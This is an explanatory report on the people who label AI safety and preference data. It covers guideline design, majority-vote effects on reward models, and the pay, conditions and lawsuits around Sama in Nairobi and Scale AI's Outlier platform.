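# Pay, Working Conditions and Neutrality Claims of the People Who Label AI Safety and Value Data

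## How people's judgements become safety and preference labels

Data annotation means labelling text, images or other material so that a computer program can learn from the labels. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large amount of text. At that stage it can reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse and dangerous instructions. Developers therefore pay annotators to judge the model's output, and train it further on those judgements. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

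A safety label is a judgement that a text, image or model answer is harmful or harmless, sometimes with a category of harm. A preference label is a judgement that one answer is better than another. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a former partner has moved away and asks how to find the new address. One of the model's two answers lists public registers and search techniques, and the other declines and suggests going through a lawyer. Someone has to decide whether the first answer is harmful and which of the two is better. The developer's staff do not have time to decide every such case, so annotators do it.

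### Guidelines

Before labelling begins, the developer writes guidelines that define the categories, give examples and settle some of the hard cases. The guidelines should also make clear whose opinion the annotator is to give. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish guidelines that call for the annotator's own view from those that require applying a rule, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. To test the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

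The first group of annotators said whether they personally found a post hateful, and their average agreement was 73.9%. The second group judged posts against detailed criteria for hate speech and reached 93.7%. The third group also judged whether posts met the criteria but received only a short definition, and their agreement was 72.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. Asking annotators to apply a standard did not visibly raise agreement unless the guidelines spelled the standard out. High agreement of this sort is evidence that annotators applied the same rule, but not that the rule is fair.

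*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two 2022 papers whose developers took different approaches. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne also finds that many instructions don't specify whose standards to apply. An annotator told to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to use company policy, personal judgement or community standards. In the case of the former partner's address, these three standards could produce three different labels.

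### Recruitment, pay and unpaid time

The developer rarely hires annotators itself and instead buys their work from an intermediary, as OpenAI did with Sama, whose annotators in Nairobi labelled toxic text. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva counts at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The count relies on public sources and is probably too low. Some of these intermediaries are outsourcing firms with employees or contract staff. Others are online platforms, which treat annotators as independent contractors and pay them for each task only if the client approves the result.

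Hourly wages and per-task rates are hard to compare, because what someone earns per hour at a per-task rate depends on how fast they work. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes annotators in Brazil who checked posts for Meta through the platform Appen. They received about $0.10 a post and had to check 40 posts an hour, or one about every 90 seconds. They earned $3.50 for a completed hour, and in many cases nothing.

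Annotators also work unpaid hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers 160 people in the United States who do annotation and related work, surveyed between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. About a quarter did unpaid training, and 53% took unpaid tests to qualify for work. On some projects, annotators who don't finish a task within its time limit lose the pay for the time they spent on it.

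The effective hourly wage is total pay divided by all the hours that the job takes:

- 29 paid hours at $15 come to $435 a week.
- Eight hours of unpaid waiting lengthen the week to 37 hours, and $435 ÷ 37 = $11.76 an hour.
- If the client also rejects two hours of finished work, pay drops to $405, and $405 ÷ 37 = $10.95 an hour.

The example combines separate survey figures and does not describe a real person. A trade union and an advocacy group recruited the survey's respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

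Measurements of working time support this, although the best data are old. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser plug-in to log 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people on Amazon's platform for small online jobs. The median rate for a stretch of work was $3.18 an hour counting only the time between accepting and submitting tasks, and $1.77 counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks as well. Clients offered $11.58 an hour on average, but those who paid less posted far more of the work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites an estimate of 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, which would cut any nominal rate by 23%.

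Intermediaries dispute that annotators' pay is low. Appen told SOMO that new rates guarantee all its annotators at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI, another platform, replied that its annotators choose when and how much they work and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum. These guarantees protect annotators much less if they cover only the time spent on tasks.

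Pay and time limits also affect the labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes annotators in poorer countries who suppress their own view and guess what the client wants, because a rejected answer earns nothing. In the US survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short for accurate work.

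### Merging the labels

Several annotators usually label the same item, and they often disagree. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), the standard way to merge their answers is a majority vote. This gives each item a single label and leaves the minority's answers out of the training data.

An invented example shows how much then depends on the annotator pool, the group from which the annotators come. Let the item be the answer that lists public registers. Members of group A flag it as harmful with probability 0.7, members of group B with probability 0.3. If 80% of the pool belongs to A, an annotator drawn at random flags the item with probability

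p = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Three annotators label the item independently. It ends up with the label "harmful" if all three flag it (probability p³) or exactly two do (3p²(1 − p)):

0.62³ + 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 = 0.238 + 0.438 = 0.677, or 67.7%.

For a pool that is only 20% A, p is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, and the same formula gives 32.3%. The item, the guidelines and the individual annotators' habits are the same in both cases, so the difference in recruitment alone roughly doubles the chance of a "harmful" label.

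It would be natural to expect more annotators to help. They make the tilt stronger:

| Annotators per item | Pool 80% A | Pool 50% A | Pool 20% A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| 3 | 67.7% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| 9 | 77.4% | 50.0% | 22.6% |
| 25 | 89.1% | 50.0% | 10.9% |

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, the majority vote of a large jury is almost certain to be right. Where annotators differ over values, the same arithmetic makes the vote almost certain to match the majority view in the pool. Adding annotators therefore removes group B's objection along with random errors.

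A developer can instead record the share of annotators who flagged the item, which preserves the disagreement. In a pool that is 80% A, that share settles near 62% as more people vote. Coyne considers a share the better measure when the aim is to learn what a community thinks, but the result still depends on who is in the pool.

Real groups may differ by less than 0.7 and 0.3, or by more on particular topics. Munir and colleagues discuss an experiment by Gordon and colleagues in which changing the mix of annotators whose judgements a toxicity model had to predict altered 14% of its classifications. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work on cases where the group that a statement attacks is a minority of the annotator pool, so the people with the most direct knowledge of the harm are outvoted.

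### Reward models, classifiers and test sets

Merged safety labels can train a classifier, a model that predicts whether a new text is harmful and can then block or filter it. Merged labels can also serve as the answer key for a test set, so a model is marked wrong when it agrees with the outvoted annotators.

Preference labels usually train a reward model. This is a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which is higher the more people would be expected to like the answer. A common form is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers to the chance that people prefer the first:

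P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the preference labels. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier version. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that commercial developers repeat the cycle with new labels and revised safety policies.

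The annotator pool's majority preference carries over into the reward model's scores. Suppose that 62% of annotators prefer the answer that refuses to help find the address. A reward model fitted to their individual labels scores the refusal 0.49 points higher. If the developer first combines the labels in sets of three by majority vote, 67.7% of the combined labels favour the refusal and its lead grows to 0.74 points. Training then pushes the chatbot towards refusal in both cases, but more strongly in the second. Members of group B receive the same chatbot as everyone else.

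### Four meanings of neutrality

Developers and researchers sometimes call annotators, or the labels they produce, neutral. The word can mean four different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Neutrality can mean that the annotator has no stance. On the address question, such an annotator would lean neither towards a worried parent who needs to reach the other parent nor towards someone hiding from a violent one. An annotator's own claim to have no stance is weak evidence. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) note in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that biases such as favouring what one already believes go unnoticed unless somebody specifically checks for them.

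Neutrality can mean that annotators follow the guidelines regardless of their own stance. This is ordinary professional discipline, and a developer can test it by comparing the labels with its own answers to the same items. Röttger and colleagues came close to this kind of neutrality by using detailed criteria. They also warn that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with personal judgement. Where the guidelines do decide the case, the label reflects the stance of whoever wrote them.

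Neutrality can mean that the annotators' stances balance across the pool. No single annotator needs to be impartial, but someone has to decide which population the pool should match, and on which characteristics. The balance can also be lost later. Coyne points out that a developer who wants a community's views defeats that purpose by removing annotators for disagreeing with the developer. Even a balanced pool doesn't give balanced labels under a majority vote. In the table above, the pool that is half A and half B flags the item half the time, so each label still reflects one side's view, and which side is random.

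Finally, neutrality can mean that the model's answer takes no side, for instance that it sets out the arguments for and against a law without recommending either position. This is a property of the text, so an annotator with strong opinions can still mark such an answer as better if the guidelines ask for it, and an annotator without opinions may prefer an answer that takes a side. Annotators also have to judge whether a given answer really takes no side, and they may well disagree.

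### Labels from people and labels from models

In 2025 and 2026, people still make some of these labels, but models make a large and growing share. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, quotes the system card released with Claude Opus 4.8, which says Anthropic engages people through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which means trying to provoke bad answers. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowd workers. The exact division of labour is hard to establish because developers rarely disclose which intermediaries they use.

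Language models now do much of the ranking of answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares the answers in place of an annotator, which is far cheaper. In a version called constitutional AI, the model applies principles written by the developer. Annotators and models also often share the work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, annotators produced a carefully verified "gold" set of preference labels, which guided language models in producing a "silver" set. The final large-scale selection of data needed no further human work. Developers also train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria a model can use to score an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks where answers can't simply be checked for correctness.

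People increasingly check labels that models have produced. For *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), two annotators compared 500 pairs of image captions without knowing which model wrote each one, and the researchers tested two model judges against the annotators' reconciled verdicts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the majority vote of three annotators with that of four model judges. Checking is a different task from labelling afresh, and Munir and colleagues report that people tend to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion when disagreeing would take more effort. A model judge may also have biases, some of which may come from the human labels it was trained on.

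Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed annotators from 30 countries, told AFP (2025) that new models will need human-verified data for as long as they rely on automated learning. But a label that a developer buys as human may come from a model. Some of the Brazilian annotators Dias interviewed were short of time and lacked proper guidelines, so they pasted the posts they were labelling into ChatGPT and let it choose the labels.

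## OpenAI's toxic-text contract with Sama in Nairobi

OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a classifier that could recognise violence, hate speech and sexual abuse in text. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) described the arrangement in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. He read hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who worked on the project.

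Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the labels helped it remove toxic text from training data and contributed to a detector that it later built into ChatGPT.

Around three dozen people did the work, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages did not fit these categories well. In March 2022 an annotator asked OpenAI's researchers how to label an explicit story that began with a rape but later became unclear about consent. Perrigo found no reply in the document where the annotator had asked, and OpenAI declined to comment.

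### Workload and counselling

Three annotators told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. Passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. An annotator would have 2.2 minutes per passage at 250 a shift, 3.6 minutes at 150 and 7.7 minutes at 70. Reading alone takes four minutes for a 1,000-word passage at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, so the higher quotas were feasible only if most passages were short.

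The value of the contracts allows a rough check on the disputed number of passages per shift. OpenAI put it at about $150,000 over the course of the partnership, which would buy 12,000 hours at the contract rate of $12.50 an hour, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. That makes about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or 200,000 at 150. Perrigo's total of "tens of thousands" is closer to the first estimate, but this doesn't settle the dispute because several annotators may have labelled the same passage.

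All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to counselling, but they said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because managers wanted them to keep labelling. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said this was incorrect and that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

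The two accounts conflict on individual sessions but may both be true otherwise, since a therapist can be available all day and still see few annotators if time in a session makes it harder to reach the day's target. Years later, Sama's workers complained to Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on working conditions, that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours (Fairwork, 2025). Sama then changed its overtime policy to count these sessions as working time.

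OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It also said it had understood that annotators could refuse any work without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. Its statement did not specify the limit, whereas the developers of some later safety datasets report a daily maximum.

### From the contract rate to take-home pay

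OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Most of the annotators were "agents", the most junior grade, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because of the explicit material, and commission for accuracy and speed. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, earned more. Sama gave Perrigo a higher range of pay than his own sources did, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of it.

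| Take-home pay per hour | Amount | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, minimum | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| Agent who met every target | $1.44 | 11.5% |
| Quality analyst who met every target | $2.00 | 16.0% |
| Sama's lowest figure | $1.46 | 11.7% |
| Sama's highest figure | $3.74 | 29.9% |

Roughly a tenth of the rate therefore reached a typical annotator as take-home pay. Not all of the remainder was profit, since it included the annotator's income tax. Sama said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, salaries and benefits, including those of the quality analysts and team leaders who worked full-time on the project.

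The share of Sama's revenue that reaches workers also depends on which staff it bills for. Suppose a team has nine agents who take home $1.32 an hour, two quality analysts who take home $2 and a leader who takes home $3.74, for a total of $19.62 an hour. If Sama bills only for the agents, it receives $112.50 an hour and 17% of that reaches the team. If it bills for all twelve people, it receives $150 and the share is 13%. Sama did not break down its other costs in its statement, so its margin on the contract remains unknown.

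### The local-wage argument

Kenya has no single minimum wage, so Perrigo used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour. An agent's $1.32 was 13% lower, and even an agent who met every target took home 5% less than the minimum. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sama, because legal minimum wages normally apply before tax and Perrigo's figures are for pay after tax. But an agent's $240 a month included a $70 bonus for explicit material, and would have been 29% lower without it.

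Sama has said elsewhere that it offered workers four times the local minimum wage, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Four times the receptionist's minimum would have been $6.08 an hour, well above the highest figure Sama gave Perrigo. The company must have been using a much lower minimum or describing other jobs.

A living wage is meant to cover a basic but decent life for a worker and their dependants. The best evidence on whether Sama paid one dates from after the OpenAI contract. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238), which Fairwork found to be above the legal minimum but below independent living-wage estimates. Sama said it followed the Anker method, a common way to calculate living wages, but it had left dependants out of the cost of food. An agent on the OpenAI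 project had earned about the same in dollars, including a bonus. Prices have risen since then, so the 2025 finding doesn't prove that the earlier wage also fell short.

The case for such jobs is that the people who take them would otherwise earn less or nothing. Sama claims to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Kenya's president, William Ruto, has promised a million jobs in digital services, and Fairwork cites a youth unemployment rate of 11.9% in the country. One annotator recalled that when Sama told the annotators it was ending the OpenAI work to protect them from toxic material, they answered that they had families to support. Most of them then moved to other projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs.

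But this argument supports keeping the jobs without justifying their terms, because a job can be better than unemployment and still pay too little for its risks. A shortage of alternatives also makes it harder for workers to ask for more. A 26-year-old image annotator told Fairwork that managers reminded staff how many people would take their jobs. Others said they lived hand to mouth or relied on loans. A raise need not have made the contract unaffordable. If Sama had paid each agent another dollar an hour before tax and passed on the whole cost, OpenAI's rate would have risen by 8%.

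After Sama refused to allow site access or a company-wide survey, Fairwork interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other organisations and a public call, so they are not a representative sample. Fairwork's score for the company fell from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3 in 2025, partly because it couldn't confirm that Sama had kept seven of its earlier promises. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked evidence of compliance, not that it proved a violation.

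### Why Sama ended the contract early

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. It said it stopped early because of a separate pilot project, begun that February, in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

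Sama said OpenAI had sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the pilot began. Sama's East African staff objected, and Sama stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had never intended to collect C4 material and blamed a miscommunication. It said it had not opened the images, so it could not confirm what they showed.

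At a meeting, human resources gave the annotators a different reason, that Sama no longer wanted to expose employees to dangerous content. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said managers had also blamed a TIME article of 14 February 2022 about Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing makes it plausible that publicity played a part, but it doesn't rule out Sama's explanation, because the image pilot also collapsed within weeks of the article.

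In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and language work and concentrate on labelling images and video. It let a $3.9 million contract with Facebook lapse, which eliminated about 200 jobs.

### Lawsuits and organising in Kenya

The main lawsuits against Sama concern Facebook moderators, who decide whether users' posts may stay online, rather than the annotators on the OpenAI project. Moderators may work all day with the same kind of material as the annotators, but a judgment in the moderators' favor would not by itself compensate the annotators.

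Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook for Sama in Nairobi, brought the first case in 2022. He alleges poor conditions and irregular pay, and says Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 other moderators sued in March 2023, alleging unlawful dismissal and damage to their mental health. They also say they were blacklisted at Majorel, the firm that took over the moderation work. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion.

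Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued that it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A labour court ruled in April 2023 that Meta could still face trial there, and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the appeal judges also overturned an order to keep paying the moderators until the case was over.

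Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings in both cases, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April it ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about an affidavit. allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents this as a victory for the moderators, but the order left their claims undecided. When the larger case returned to court on 19 October 2026, the judges had still made no findings on the allegations, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

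Meta also faces a Kenyan lawsuit over hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The lawsuit concerns Facebook's algorithms and has no bearing on annotators' pay.

In May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union, the first of its kind in Africa according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Kenyan annotators also have their own body, the Data Labelers Association, which in October 2025 was considering legal action against Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. Annotators told AFP that Remotasks had cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Scale AI said that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid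 for all completed tasks.

Kenyan workers have also gone to court over a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, the 35 petitioners say that the Senate failed to consult the public and that the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. If parliament passed such a bill, future claimants might win a case about working conditions but be unable to collect damages from anyone.

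### The redundancies of April 2026

After leaving moderation, Sama continued to label data for Meta's AI systems. Its Nairobi staff labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's models to interpret what a wearer sees. In February 2026 workers told two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, that the footage showed people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Meta suspended its work with Sama the following month and then ended it. On 16 April Sama gave notice that it would make 1,108 employees redundant.

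The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, said the workers had only six days' notice (LiFO, *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's reporting). *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes an annotator it calls Grace, who had been at Sama for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax. Sama offered the departing staff counselling, but Grace distrusted the counsellors because she had seen them having lunch with senior managers.

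The companies and their critics explain Meta's exit differently. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, and that Sama rejected this. Sama's public explanation was that "client programs evolve". It had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026).

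Grace said that her employer had blamed the Swedish articles. She recalled that Meta emptied the work queues on the night they appeared, and that a search followed for the people who had talked to the journalists. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) speculates that Meta wanted to distance itself from an investigation that Kenya's data protection authority had confirmed on 31 March. The labour rights group Equidem points to the lawsuits and, in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, accuses Meta of cutting ties to evade accountability.

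The sequence of events fits Grace's explanation best, though she is one anonymous witness repeating what managers told her. It is also compatible with Meta's explanation, since a company might well treat a leak, or poor handling of intimate footage, as a breach of its standards, and Meta did not make clear in its public statement which standards it meant. The lawsuits explain the timing less well, because Meta had been a defendant since 2022 without ending its annotation work at Sama, and leaving Nairobi does not end the cases.

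### Who answers for annotators' conditions

OpenAI and Meta both pointed to Sama as the employer, and an intermediary usually is the legal employer. Outsourcing through intermediaries is common. In SOMO's March 2026 report, Silva identified at least 30 of them and found that Amazon appeared to use 18, while Google and Microsoft each appeared to use 15. The five developers she studied did not include OpenAI, which does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses.

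Silva argues that developers influence working conditions even when they don't employ the workers. A single client can account for 14% to 48% of an intermediary's revenue and can turn to other suppliers. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue before announcing the end of their contract in 2024. A year earlier, annotators in the United States working on Google's AI through Appen had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google cited efficiency as its reason for ending the contract, and the timing alone does not prove that the raise was the cause. Appen afterwards cut at least 100 jobs among its direct employees.

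Clients can also control the work itself and see how fast each annotator does it, even when an intermediary is the formal employer. Grace told Arends that she worked entirely in Meta's software, which recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks, while Sama tracked only her attendance.

The developers reply that they set standards for suppliers. Amazon told Silva that its suppliers must maintain safe conditions and treat workers with dignity, and Meta says its contractors must pay above the industry standard in their markets. Silva found little public information about how companies enforce these rules. Fairwork had assessed four of the intermediaries on her list, and each scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, but none guaranteed a living wage.

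Silva attributes low pay in large part to price pressure from clients, but this explanation fits the OpenAI contract less well. OpenAI paid Sama six to nine times what the annotators took home, so a higher rate would not necessarily have raised their wages. A contract clause setting their minimum pay would have raised them more directly, provided that OpenAI checked the payslips. *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, describes the wider problem as a mismatch between where companies earn money from data work and where the law holds someone accountable for its conditions.

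That mismatch now matters to the moderators with claims against Sama. In November 2026 the company told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and it cited the lawsuits (Perrigo 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). The Oversight Lab has called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). If the moderators win, Sama may have little left to pay them, and their compensation could depend on whether the court also holds Meta liable.

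## Scale AI's Outlier platform and the lawsuits over contractor pay

Outlier, a platform owned by the San Francisco company Scale AI, treats its annotators as independent contractors and pays them only for tasks, whereas Sama employed its annotators in Nairobi on a monthly salary. The European privacy group noyb says Outlier opened in 2023 and has more than 900,000 freelancers. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that Outlier's clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google, and that Meta owns 49% of Scale.

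Annotators have sued Scale and two competitors, Surge AI and Mercor, for misclassification, which means treating workers as independent contractors when they are legally employees. In California, independent contractors receive only what their contract provides, while employees must receive at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, including compulsory training, as well as overtime pay, breaks and reimbursement for equipment.

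### From recruitment to suspension

Outlier advertises online for people with academic qualifications, professional experience or particular languages. Recruits upload an identity document, film their face for the verification company Persona and sign a non-disclosure agreement. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* gives the most detailed account of what happens next. Its reporters contacted more than 200 people on four continents and held over 50 in-depth interviews with annotators at Outlier and its competitors. Most of the Outlier annotators didn't know which company their work was for, because projects had code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics.

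Before a project begins, annotators study its instructions and train for it, mostly without pay. Outlier's terms do not promise work, and John, a doctoral student in Brighton, spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. When tasks do appear, they go into a shared queue, and whoever is there first gets them. An annotator in Portugal described emails at one in the morning announcing new tasks that were gone by breakfast.

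Each task has a time limit, and an on-screen timer from the software firm Hubstaff records the minutes. Annotators can pause it to go to the toilet, but the break is unpaid. Those who run out of time can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate. Some projects have a second limit, and annotators who exceed it earn nothing for the entire task. An American teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, and faced losing all pay for the task when time ran out.

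Outlier pays annotators after checking that their work is correct. DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, found no clear process in Outlier's terms for annotators to appeal if it refuses to pay for their work. The terms also let Outlier withhold payments while it investigates a suspected violation and keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds one, according to Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*. Outlier can also close an account without notice and for any reason.

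One annotator in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned between $20 and $30 by comparing pairs of model answers for about five hours a day over three days. While the payment was pending, Outlier suspended the annotator's account for an unspecified policy breach and paid nothing. Scale did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions, so only the annotator's version is available. Under Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, however, annotators can lose access to tasks or their whole account for a breach.

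Scale's older platform, Remotasks, left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale first said it had given three weeks' notice, but later admitted that operational errors had kept the notices from reaching the Kenyan annotators. Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who spent six years interviewing annotators, mostly in Venezuela, described the episode in a November 2026 essay for the magazine Rest of World. In the essay, which the Argentine news site Infobae summarises, Posada also traces Outlier's clause on closing accounts, word for word, to the 2021 Remotasks terms.

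### What the advertised rates compare

Posada collected pay rates from Outlier's advertisements. The platform offers physicians in the United States up to $180 an hour, people who work in Swahili in Tanzania up to $12.50, and people who work in Tagalog in the Philippines up to $7.50. The highest rate is 24 times the lowest.

Cook describes the American and Philippine jobs as the same work, which overstates what the rates show. Few people can do the work of a cardiologist on Outlier, who designs complex heart cases, checks model-written reports and ranks the model's answers. The 24-fold gap therefore combines the effects of qualification, language and country. Isolating the effect of country would require comparing people with the same qualification doing the same task in different places. Country does play some part, since Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training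 workers* reports Scale's statement that its rates reflect skills, project details and location.

Specialists outside medicine earn much less than $180. AFP found Outlier advertising $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or programming in Spanish. Each of these rates is offered for a particular project and can drop when that project ends. The journalist Josh Dzieza, whose interviews with more than 30 annotators Posada cites, spoke to a designer who had labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Days after the project closed, the same work returned under another name at $16 an hour.

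Differences in pay between countries have created a trade in accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Scale therefore has good reason to check who is working. The trade also matters to developers who want labels from a particular population, because someone in another country may be using a German account they bought or rented.

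### How a task timer lowers the hourly wage

The French technology site Clubic gives the terms of an Outlier task as 20 minutes at $20 an hour, with pay halved for annotators who take longer. It does not specify whether the lower rate applies only to the extra minutes or to the whole task. The difference is large:

| Minutes taken | Hourly pay if half rate applies to extra minutes | Hourly pay if half rate applies to the whole task |
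|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 25 | $18.00 | $10.00 |
| 30 | $16.67 | $10.00 |
| 40 | $15.00 | $10.00 |

If the half rate applies only to the last ten minutes, an annotator who needs 30 minutes earns $6.67 for the first 20 and $1.67 for the rest. The total is $8.33, or $16.67 an hour. If the half rate applies throughout, the task pays $5, or $10 an hour. On a project that pays nothing after a second limit, the annotator could earn nothing for the same half hour.

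Unpaid training lowers these figures further. John spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on training over three months, so a quarter of his time was unpaid. At that ratio, $16.67 becomes $12.50 and $10 becomes $7.50. John's own starting rate was $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. At that rate, he would have earned $540 for all 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, well below the minimum.

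If the penalty applies to the whole task, pay also drops suddenly. Submitting after 20 minutes earns $6.67, but submitting after 21 earns $3.50, and the annotator would have to work 40 minutes to earn $6.67 again. Someone who is still unsure at minute 19 which of two answers is better therefore has a strong reason to choose one and submit, though the hurried label may still be correct.

Bonuses add to the pressure. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years with the Paris research group DiPLab, told Reuters that the platform had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, or 50 cents to $1 per task. An annotator working all 24 hours would have 7.2 minutes for each task, and one working 16 hours would have 4.8.

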